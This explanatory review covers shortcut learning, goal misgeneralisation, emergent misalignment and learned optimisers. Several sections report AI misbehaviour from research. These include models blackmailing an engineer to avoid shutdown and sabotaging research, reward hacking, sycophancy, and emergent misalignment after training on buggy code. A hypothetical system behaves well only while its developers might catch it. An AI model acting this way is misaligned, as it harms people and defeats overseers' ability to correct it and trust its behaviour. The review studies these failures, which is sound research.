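Of all the weights that fit, 0.1 and 0.3 have the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent from zero finds this smallest solution, a fact D'Amour and colleagues also use in their analysis of a simple network. Other starting weights lead to different solutions. Each step moves w₂ three times as far as w₁, so weights that start at 0.5 and 0 end at 0.55 and 0.15. Losing feature 2 then reduces the prediction to 0.55. Two seeds that set different starting weights can therefore give the same training error but different behaviour.

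The solution also depends on the features' units. If the designer divides feature 2 by three before training, both weights end at 0.5. Adding one example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would remove the ambiguity, because only the weights 1 and 0 fit both it and the original data. But gradient descent would approach these weights slowly if such examples made up a tiny share of the data.

### A preference for simple functions

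Inductive bias is the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers have usually described it as a preference for simple functions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. The networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made almost no difference. On artificial data, networks used the simplest feature even when more complex ones predicted the label better.

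Part of the preference for simple solutions exists before training starts. *Neural Redshift* (2024) finds that networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions, so gradient descent can't be the only cause.

The preference for simple functions does not suit every problem. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed this preference by learning a new activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, for each kind of task. For classifying images, the learned activation functions were close to the standard ones and barely improved accuracy. They helped considerably for predicting numerical values and for data in tables, where the improved networks computed more complex functions.

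The training algorithm also affects which solution a network learns. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a faster method that some developers of large language models have adopted. In the simple networks they could analyse mathematically, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first and adds others one at a time, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate. They then trained networks on handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position indicated the correct answer. The network trained with gradient descent read the digits better when the pixel was faint, and the one trained with Muon read them better when it was bright.

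In the two-feature example, feature 2 gets most of the weight because it is larger, which makes it easier to learn from. Simplicity can't explain the difference in weight, because relying on feature 1 alone is just as simple as relying on feature 2 alone.

### A preference for features that are easy to learn

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They built data with two features, one right 90% of the time and the other 85%, and made one more available by amplifying it. When the less predictive feature's signal was 64 times as strong as the other's, networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. Enlarging an object in an image had a similar effect.

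Hermann and colleagues' explanation isn't circular, because they set each feature's availability themselves instead of inferring it from what the networks learned. They also found that linear models, such as the one in the two-feature example, were nearly unbiased. This is probably because the two features in their data often disagreed, so the data determined one best set of weights. In the two-feature example, the features never disagree.

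Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, connect ease of learning to speed. In a mathematical approximation that holds for very wide networks, training reduces the error in separate components, and after time t the share of each that remains is

e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the network responds to that component. If one component's λ is ten times another's, the first error is down to 1% when the second is still at 63%. Lim and colleagues show that features shared by most of the training examples have a larger λ. In a standard set of bird photographs, for instance, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water, so the background is quick to learn. Such features also keep more influence after training has finished, as long as examples within each group vary.

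The exact results apply to linear networks, although experiments with more complex networks suggest similar behavior. Ranking features by how easy they are to learn also can't fully explain Yang and Park's models, which had identical designs and data. How easily a model later learned a feature depended on how its own pretraining had gone.

### Why shortcuts can win against a perfect feature

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a model can rely on a shortcut even when the intended feature alone always predicts the answer correctly.

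In one experiment, a linear model was trained on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was the correct label, +1 or −1. Another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The remaining 298 were noise. The model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on a test in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

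Puli and colleagues trace this to the margin, the amount by which an answer falls on the correct side. With a standard classification loss, a linear model that can separate the classes tends towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The shortcut needs a weight of 0.1 to reach that margin, while the true feature needs a weight of 1. The shortcut gets about 100 examples wrong, but with so many noise inputs the model can memorise those exceptions with little additional weight. Loss functions that push all the margins towards the same value reduced the reliance on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks. Lim and colleagues find that shortcuts can still dominate when training controls the margins, so the margin is probably one cause among several.

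Hermann and colleagues call the tendency a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear networks, but the seed studies suggest that its strength varies considerably. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and measured whether each version associated jobs with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. It had little to do with the version's accuracy, so a version could score well without relying heavily on the stereotype.

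### When does simplicity help?

A preference for simplicity helps when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the training data well. In another experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, a network had to translate the same four numbers from seven input codes into seven output channels. It trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. Ordinary gradient descent found one shared rule, which is simpler than 14 separate ones, so the network also handled the other 35 pairings. When trained with the simplified version of Muon, the network fitted the 14 pairings perfectly but memorised each one and failed on the rest.

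The same preference produces a shortcut when something simpler than the intended rule fits almost as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when this will happen by treating training as data compression. They compare rules by the total number of bits needed to describe the training labels:

L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's imperfect predictions. L is estimated from how much data a network needs to learn the rule, so rules that can be learned from less data count as simpler.

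In the experiments, networks sorted handwritten digits into small and large. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. A watermark was more reliable within the training data, but using it meant memorising many patterns that might not appear elsewhere. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Rule | L | D | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 10,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
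|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 | **600** | 5,100 | 500,100 |
| Digit shape (intended) | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | **2,000** | 101,000 |
| Watermark | 10,000 | 0.05 | 10,050 | 10,500 | **60,000** |

With little data, the colour rule gives the shortest total description. With more data, the intended rule saves more bits than it adds, and with a great deal more, so does memorising the watermarks. More data can therefore move a model away from one shortcut and later towards another. Across their experiments, Marty and colleagues found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted switching points and those of real networks. However, the networks switched gradually, and the theory assumes that each rule uses entirely separate features, which is rarely true of real tasks.

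The switch from colour to shape comes at

N = (L_shape − L_colour) / (D_colour − D_shape)

which is 2,250 in the invented example. If two rules make the same predictions on all the training data, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the switch never comes. The two-feature example is such a case, and a million more examples with x₂ = 3x₁ would not change the result. What helps is variety that makes the shortcut fail more often in training.

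### Why a good test score can't settle it

Without further assumptions, a designer cannot find the intended solution by training many models and keeping the one with the best held-out accuracy, as Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) explain in *Predicting is not Understanding*. Suppose every bird in a set of photographs is in the countryside and every car is in a city. A model that recognises shapes and a model that recognises backgrounds will both label the held-out photographs correctly, because those come from the same collection. A photograph of a bird in a street would distinguish the two models, but the collection has none, and adding more photographs of the same kind would not help.

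A general rule such as "prefer shapes" would not solve the problem either, since colour may be the better guide for reading traffic signs. The missing information has to come from another source, such as test examples from the new setting, training data from several settings, or expert knowledge of which features should matter.

In practice, models that do better on familiar data often do better on unfamiliar data too. D'Amour and colleagues found some sign of this among 30 copies of a large image classifier. The copies' ranking on ordinary photographs had a correlation of 0.47 with their ranking on objects in unusual settings, but on the corrupted photographs, the researchers could not rule out a correlation of zero. Such a link is one of the further assumptions, and designers have to check it for each change they expect in the data. Similarly, an agent's training reward can't always show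 which goal the agent has learned.

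## Can a model learn the wrong goal from a correct reward?

Suppose an agent earns points only for reaching a coin, and the coin is always at the far end of the course. Going to the coin and going to the far end then earn the same points, so the reward, though correct, doesn't favour either goal during training. If the agent learns to go to the far end, nobody will notice until someone moves the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

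Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation can look the same to an observer, but the scores differ. The CoastRunners boat kept collecting points while it circled a lagoon because the score was faulty. An agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly in the new situation, and its designers would agree with the low score. An agent can also fail more simply, by no longer doing anything sensible.

| Failure | Is the reward correct? | Score when it happens | Behaviour |
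|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | No | High | Competent but unwanted |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes | Low | Competent but unwanted |
| Loss of competence | Yes | Low | Stuck or aimless |

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with CoinRun, a simple platform game. Software generates its levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

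The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random seeds did the same. They may not have ignored the coin entirely, because they missed it less often than the researchers estimated for an agent that couldn't see the coin and only hit it by chance.

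Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and larger shares reduced it further. The other 98% still fitted both rules. The original training levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position, but only varying that position could separate the two rules.

In a maze game, agents learned to go to the upper right corner because the cheese they had to find was always there. Researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and enlarged the region in steps. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. Agents may learn more from exceptions that are far from the usual place, since an agent heading for the corner will pass close to cheese that has moved only slightly. This is a guess based on comparing two different games.

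An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the reward. In another game, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys they were already carrying.

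### Following the wrong guide

Langosco and colleagues built their games to produce the failure, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that nobody had planned. An agent in a simulated landscape had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one, and it could see the rewards it had received. In training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

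The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could see the penalties, so it had enough information to notice the problem. But the partner had never been wrong in training, so checking its route against the rewards had probably never helped.

When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of competence is fairly harmless here, because an agent that does nothing or wanders about usually ends up with a reward of 0 or 1. Following the bad guide reduced the reward much more because the agent was still good at getting around obstacles and reaching the wrong spheres.

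These cases show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but they give little evidence of how often it does. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to show misgeneralisation. They suggest estimating how often a model pursues the wrong goal when designers vary something that was constant throughout training.

### The same ambiguity in language models

Shah and colleagues found similar behaviour, without any RL, in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten example conversations in which the model evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it generated the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The examples were consistent both with asking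 only for unknown values and with always asking at least one question.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses this kind of ambiguity to create a sycophantic model, one that tells users they are right when they aren't. In its training data, the user always gives a correct answer and the model always confirms it. Designers would approve of every example, but a model that confirms whatever the user says would give the same responses. The researchers test which rule the model learned by giving it wrong answers.

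Outside such experiments, it can be hard to tell whether the reward was correct. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, on people's preferences so that it would be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Perhaps it had learned to be informative whatever the question, because most of its training questions were innocent. But OpenAI had told the people who compared answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred this kind of advice, in which case the reward was incorrect. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

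### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on buggy code. The models then gave harmful answers in contexts unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reviews the experiments that followed. Other teams produced the same effect by training models on incorrect medical advice. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the effect in models that had learned to reward hack in a set-up similar to production training.

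One might suspect that any further training wears away a model's earlier safety training. The control experiments are evidence against this, because harmless versions of the same datasets did not produce comparable misalignment. The effect is also easy to reproduce. Turner and colleagues found it in several families of models and with several datasets. They found it when training changed all of a model's weights, and also when training could only add a very simple correction to them. In this second method, called rank-1 LoRA, training leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns two vectors, a and b, so that the model uses

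W + baᵀ

instead. Training can adjust a and b but not the individual entries of the matrix, so quite a small change to a model can be enough to alter its behaviour broadly.

Emergent misalignment involves an ambiguity like the one in CoinRun, but it is not quite goal misgeneralisation in the same sense, because the training examples are themselves bad. Both "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful in general" fit a dataset of bad medical advice. The model may become harmful in general because it already represents harmful characters from its earlier training, an explanation that *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* attributes to Wang and colleagues. Strengthening one of these characters may be easier than learning to be harmful on only one topic. If so, inductive bias again determines which of the solutions that fit the data the model learns.

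In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule for one of these datasets. They found no convincing runs that fitted the data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The harm also spread unevenly, with models answering some questions much worse than others. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. This fits the idea that the training draws on associations the model already had.

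We would expect a model trained with a verifier that accepts exploits to write bad programs that pass their tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward hacking result suggests that the model may also behave worse in conversations where there is no test to pass.

### Training that improves behaviour elsewhere

Training can also spread good behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic reported that in fictional dilemmas, language models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this and how to stop it.

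The researchers mostly blame a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations with a user, while in the dilemmas the model was acting as an agent with tools. They think that in situations that safety training didn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

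The team first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the tests, using only responses in which the model did not do the harmful thing. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to be open and respect rules, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses, the model acted equally well but was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation.

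In their last dataset, by contrast, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Another copy of Claude had rewritten each answer to match the company's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 then misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
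|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with more ethical reasoning (about 30 million) | 3% |
| The same method with more data (85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, answers not rewritten | 19% |
| Advice to users, answers rewritten (3 million) | about 1% |

The rewritten advice worked as well as 28 times as much data about similar dilemmas. The original advice barely helped, so the subject matter can't explain the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right teaches more than demonstrating it. That is plausible, but the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways.

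Training on dilemmas similar to the tests was inefficient, and worse, it reduced misbehaviour in those tests without reducing it in separate automated audits, which look for a broader range of problems. The advice dataset did improve the audit results. Anthropic had used similar dilemmas to train the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. If a developer trains a model on cases close to a test, the test may therefore no longer reveal whether the model misbehaves elsewhere.

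The team also reduced blackmail by training a model on text about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, none of which was written to target blackmail. In the largest version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted when they applied RL to a smaller model trained on such documents. In a separate experiment, they added tool descriptions to some of the ordinary safety conversations used in RL. The tools were never useful, but behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster. This resembles moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels, because tools had been consistently absent from the earlier training.

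Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show even more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the last stage of training can be ambiguous. They first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents used in the earlier stage.

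These successes may not be typical. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes for another Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' own results largely support this. The team tried many versions of their datasets, and the obvious first one transferred badly. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewards that.

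These studies can't settle whether bad behaviour spreads more easily than good behaviour, though they might suggest that it does, because they use different standards for each. A model that gives harmful answers to 5% of unrelated questions counts as evidence that misalignment has spread, but if safety training leaves a model misbehaving in 5% of unfamiliar situations, people may well say that the training has failed to generalise. A fair comparison would need to start from the same model and measure how much each kind of training changes its answers to the same questions.

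### Is "goal" the right word?

Some of these failures look like ordinary mistakes under distribution shift. The copies of BERT that relied on word overlap also did well on familiar examples and badly on unfamiliar ones, and nobody says their goal was to find overlapping words. Shah and colleagues use "goal" in a deliberately limited sense. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at the corresponding task, whether or not the model represents that goal internally or wants to reach it. To count a failure as learning the wrong goal, they also require that the model could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra training.

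Langosco and colleagues ask for more. They compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. One treats the system as an agent choosing actions to reach some goal R, and the other as a device following a fixed rule d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the weight each possible goal or rule gets in advance. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the reward is low and that p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

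The researchers tested the formula on a small grid. Paths that led efficiently to the wrong square received a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, while paths that mostly wandered at random received about 7%. The researchers had constructed these paths themselves, so the test shows only that the definition separates clear cases. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

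Attributing a goal to a model is more useful when it leads to a testable prediction. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall" both explain why an agent runs to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested these explanations by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The critic, however, which predicts future reward during training, predicted the most reward when the agent was touching the wall, and seeing the coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The parts of the system therefore didn't all share a single goal. "Go right" is also barely a goal, since a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles could produce much the same behaviour. The maze is a better example of a goal, because reaching the corner of an unfamiliar maze takes a different series of turns each time.

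The word "goal" fits language models less well. If Claude Sonnet 4 had a settled goal of avoiding shutdown or finishing its assigned mission, giving it another name should make little difference to its behaviour. Emergent misalignment also spreads unevenly, which looks more like a change in the character the model tends to play than a new goal it pursues everywhere.

One of Shah and colleagues' hypothetical cases does require a stronger sense of "goal". They imagine one system that does its task as intended, and another that has a different goal but knows its developers will shut it down if it behaves badly. The two behave identically in training, so a correct reward can't distinguish them. Training on more varied situations may not help either, because the second system will behave well whenever it expects bad behaviour to be caught. To do this, it would have to represent its own goal and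 plan around its developers. None of the game experiments tested for that, and Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not show an agent had learned to optimise internally.

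## Can a learned optimiser beat one designed by hand?

Some networks do learn to optimise, because people train them to. An optimiser is the rule that changes a model's weights during training. The simplest is gradient descent, the method in the two-feature example:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − αgₜ

θₜ is the weights at step t, gₜ is the gradient (the slopes of the loss), and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Most developers use a refinement such as Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. This keeps weights with steep slopes from moving much further than the others. AdamW, a close variant, is the usual standard of comparison.

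A learned optimiser replaces αgₜ with the output of a function U:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − U(gₜ, …; λ)

U can be a small neural network or a formula assembled by computer search, and λ stands for U's adjustable numbers. U can also take in past gradients, the current loss or the fraction of training completed. Most learned optimisers apply the same kind of calculation to every weight, so a rule learned on small models can run on large ones.

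### An inner loop and an outer loop

Finding good values for λ takes two loops. The inner loop uses the rule to train a model for N steps, usually from random weights. The outer loop scores the result, often by the model's final loss or its average loss during training, then adjusts λ and runs the inner loop again. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

In principle, calculus can trace how a small change in λ affects the final loss. Over thousands of inner steps, though, the calculated slopes tend to explode or vanish. Many researchers therefore estimate the slope by trial. They add a small random change ε to λ and run the inner loop, then subtract the same change and run it again. With P such pairs, the estimate is

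(1 / 2σ²P) Σ ε [L(λ + ε) − L(λ − ε)]

where L is the outer score (lower is better) and σ is the typical size of the changes. The method is expensive because each estimate involves training many models.

### VeLO

Researchers had searched for simple update formulas since the 1990s. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, used a neural network with memory instead. It beat general-purpose optimisers on the tasks it was trained for and also worked on new tasks with similar structure. Getting such optimisers to work on very different tasks proved much harder.

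In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) at Google tried to solve this with scale. They trained an optimiser on a huge variety of automatically generated tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is Google's AI chip). For each block of weights in the model being trained, a larger network sets up a tiny one with four units per layer, and the tiny network computes the update for each weight. This keeps the computation per weight low.

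On 83 test tasks, VeLO trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on about half of them it was more than four times as fast. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 runs of a strong hand-designed optimiser, each with different settings. Unusually, the loss often dropped sharply just before the end of training, and step sizes within one model could differ by a factor of a million, which the team saw in none of the hand-designed optimisers it examined.

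Metz and colleagues also looked for cases where VeLO fails. It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters, and training was unstable on a language model with 8 billion. On a network that predicts properties of materials, it did far better than the usual optimiser for up to about 150,000 steps, but from 200,000 steps its results got worse even in absolute terms. It also did poorly in RL, where in one set-up a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

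In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks from a standard benchmark. They measured how long each optimiser took to reach a target on the training data and on held-out data. An optimiser scores 1 if it was the fastest on all four tasks.

| Optimiser | Speed on training data | Speed on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
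| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW (an Adam variant) | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told to expect 25% fewer steps | 0.16 | 0.74 |

VeLO's strong results on held-out data are surprising because its outer loop scored it only on training loss. Rezk and colleagues suggest that some of these models do worse on new data when they fit the training data too closely, so VeLO may have benefited from fitting it less closely. They also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. A user has to set the number of training steps in advance, and on two of the tasks this number determined whether VeLO reached the training target at all.

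The two studies are compatible because the 83 tasks resembled VeLO's training tasks, while the benchmark tasks were larger and less similar to them. Four tasks are too few to rank the optimisers precisely, but the hand-designed optimisers in the independent test used default settings, so they had no advantage over VeLO from extra tuning.

### Lion

The other approach is to search for a short formula. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, wrote AdamW as a program and used an evolutionary search to modify it. The search kept 1,000 programs at a time. At each step it picked two at random, copied the better one with a random change, and discarded the oldest. Starting from AdamW mattered, because the best of 2 million randomly generated programs was still much worse than AdamW.

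The winning program contained some odd operations, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine, which the researchers removed without loss. It also divided a number by the square root of its own square, which is a roundabout way of taking its sign. The simplified rule, Lion, is

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − α(u + cw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

where w is a weight, g its gradient and m a running average of past gradients. The constant c sets how strongly the rule shrinks large weights. Apart from that shrinkage, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, and only the direction depends on the gradients. Lion stores one running average per weight where AdamW stores two, so it needs less memory.

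People had designed sign-based optimisers before Lion. Lion's new feature is that the latest gradient has a 10% weight in the blend that decides the step but only a 1% weight in the stored average. When Chen and colleagues used the same percentage for both, the rule did worse than AdamW. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that a separate evolutionary search also produced sign-based updates, so it is less likely that Lion's use of them was a fluke of one search.

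Lion raised the accuracy of some image models by up to 2 percentage points, and Google adopted it for a model behind its search advertising. It had little or no advantage with small batches of data. Lion did not change how well language models with up to 7.5 billion parameters predicted text from a very large dataset, but the models did somewhat better on other language tasks.

### What the outer loop leaves out

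A model with one weight shows why a learned optimiser can fail on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose the loss is ½aw², where a sets the steepness of the slope. The gradient is aw, so each step of gradient descent with step size α multiplies w by (1 − αa). If the outer loop can choose only α, and a is 1 in every training task, the best choice is α = 1, which brings the loss to zero in one step. On a new task with a = 3, the same rule multiplies w by −2 at every step. After ten steps, w is 1,024 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

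A more flexible rule could estimate a from the gradients and set α to 1/a, which would work on both tasks. But once it had estimated a, it would score no better on the training tasks, so the outer objective would not favour it. The outer objective is under-specified in the same way as the objectives of ordinary models.

VeLO's failures fit this explanation. Its outer loop included very few models with 25 million parameters or more, no runs longer than 200,000 steps, and no RL. Every inner run also started from random weights, and VeLO did badly when it had to continue training a partly trained model. A rule may fail on tasks missing from its training, but it doesn't always. VeLO did well at training a system that detects objects in photographs, although its outer loop included no such system.

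The choice of score also matters. VeLO was scored only on the final loss, so the loss can level off or even rise partway through training, and a user who stops early may get a poor model. In the search that produced Lion, programs often kept improving on the small test tasks while getting worse on a task about 500 times larger. Chen and colleagues call this meta-overfitting. They dealt with it by testing promising programs on larger and larger tasks and keeping those that still beat the baseline.

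### Newer learned optimisers

Recent work has made learned optimisers more reliable and greatly reduced the compute needed to train them, partly by leaving less for the outer loop to learn. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) meta-trained an optimiser for only 4.5 GPU-hours on tiny image-recognition tasks. The optimiser then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the models used in meta-training, and beat AdamW and VeLO.

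Celo2 rescales each update to a standard size and lets the user set the learning rate. In the one-weight example, a person facing the steeper task could then try a smaller α. Celo2 also uses a step from the hand-designed optimiser Muon to even out updates across a matrix of weights, and it uses AdamW to update some of the weights. A version without these two additions still trained a smaller language model stably, though not as well.

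Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, studied long training runs. When every inner run starts from random weights, the outer loop keeps training the rule on the early steps long after it handles them well. The researchers therefore saved a model at its lowest loss, just before training stalled or went wrong, and started many later runs from there. Early in meta-training, they also trained the rule to imitate AdamW or Muon.

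With this method, Celo2 beat tuned versions of AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion. In a third study, *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026), an optimiser trained on runs of 160 steps matched Adam on a version of BERT about 10,000 times larger than the models it was trained on, although Adam still handled BERT's input and output layers.

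A learned optimiser can therefore beat a good hand-designed one, but the best hand-designed one was still ahead at the largest size in these comparisons, which is small compared with today's leading language models. The Celo2 and long-run studies share an author, so an independent test like the one VeLO had would be valuable.

### A learning rule for reinforcement learning

An RL algorithm determines both the size of each step and what an agent learns from its experience. In most algorithms, the agent predicts something useful, such as the future reward from each action, and people have always chosen what it predicts. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) tested whether a program could discover alternatives. The rule it learned on simple tasks, such as grid worlds, carried over to Atari video games.

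DeepMind's much larger follow-up, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. On the project page *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain that each agent produces a policy and extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A shared meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets for both the policy and the predictions. The agent then updates its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first.

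The outer loop measures how well the agents perform after learning this way. It calculates how changes to the meta-network would have altered their rewards, then adjusts the meta-network to increase those rewards. Hundreds of agents can learn in parallel, each in its own environment. After discovery, the meta-network's weights stay fixed, and new agents can use it to learn in other games.

The team discovered the first version, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They tested it without further adjustment on two collections not used in discovery: ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both collections to the discovery games to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on NetHack, the survival game Crafter and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Across the benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or were competitive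 with the best existing algorithms. They also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used in discovery, and improved as more games, and more varied ones, were used to discover them.

The extra predictions carried information about events a moderate time ahead. Some were linked to upcoming large rewards, and others to how uncertain the agent's policy would be, meaning how evenly it would spread its probability over the available actions. Nobody had specified either as a prediction target, so this part of the rule is a good candidate for a novel solution.

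Later results are more mixed. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared Disco103 with DQN, a well-known hand-designed algorithm that learns to predict the future reward from each action. The table shows average scores over five agents (higher is better).

| Game | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 874 | 409 |
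| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN was ahead on four of the six games. The agents were small, took numbers describing the game as input instead of screen images, and trained for 4 million steps. The agents in DiscoRL's discovery process trained for between 20 million and 200 million steps. Disco103 may be a poor fit for short training with small networks, a setting its outer loop never evaluated.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested how Disco103 copes with change by reversing the controls of a simple catching game partway through training. Disco103 recovered much better than DQN when DQN was learning from a larger store of past experience, much of it from before the reversal, but slightly worse when both stores were the same size. Its advantage in the first comparison therefore reflected the difference in stored data more than the learning rule.

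Multi-agent tasks are even less like the discovery games. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-designed method for training teams. In a cooperative cooking game, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with. With unfamiliar partners, they scored 3.0 and Disco103's agents scored 10.0. In a navigation task, MAPPO was ahead after about 130,000 steps and Disco103 was ahead after about a million, so the winner again depended on how long training lasted.

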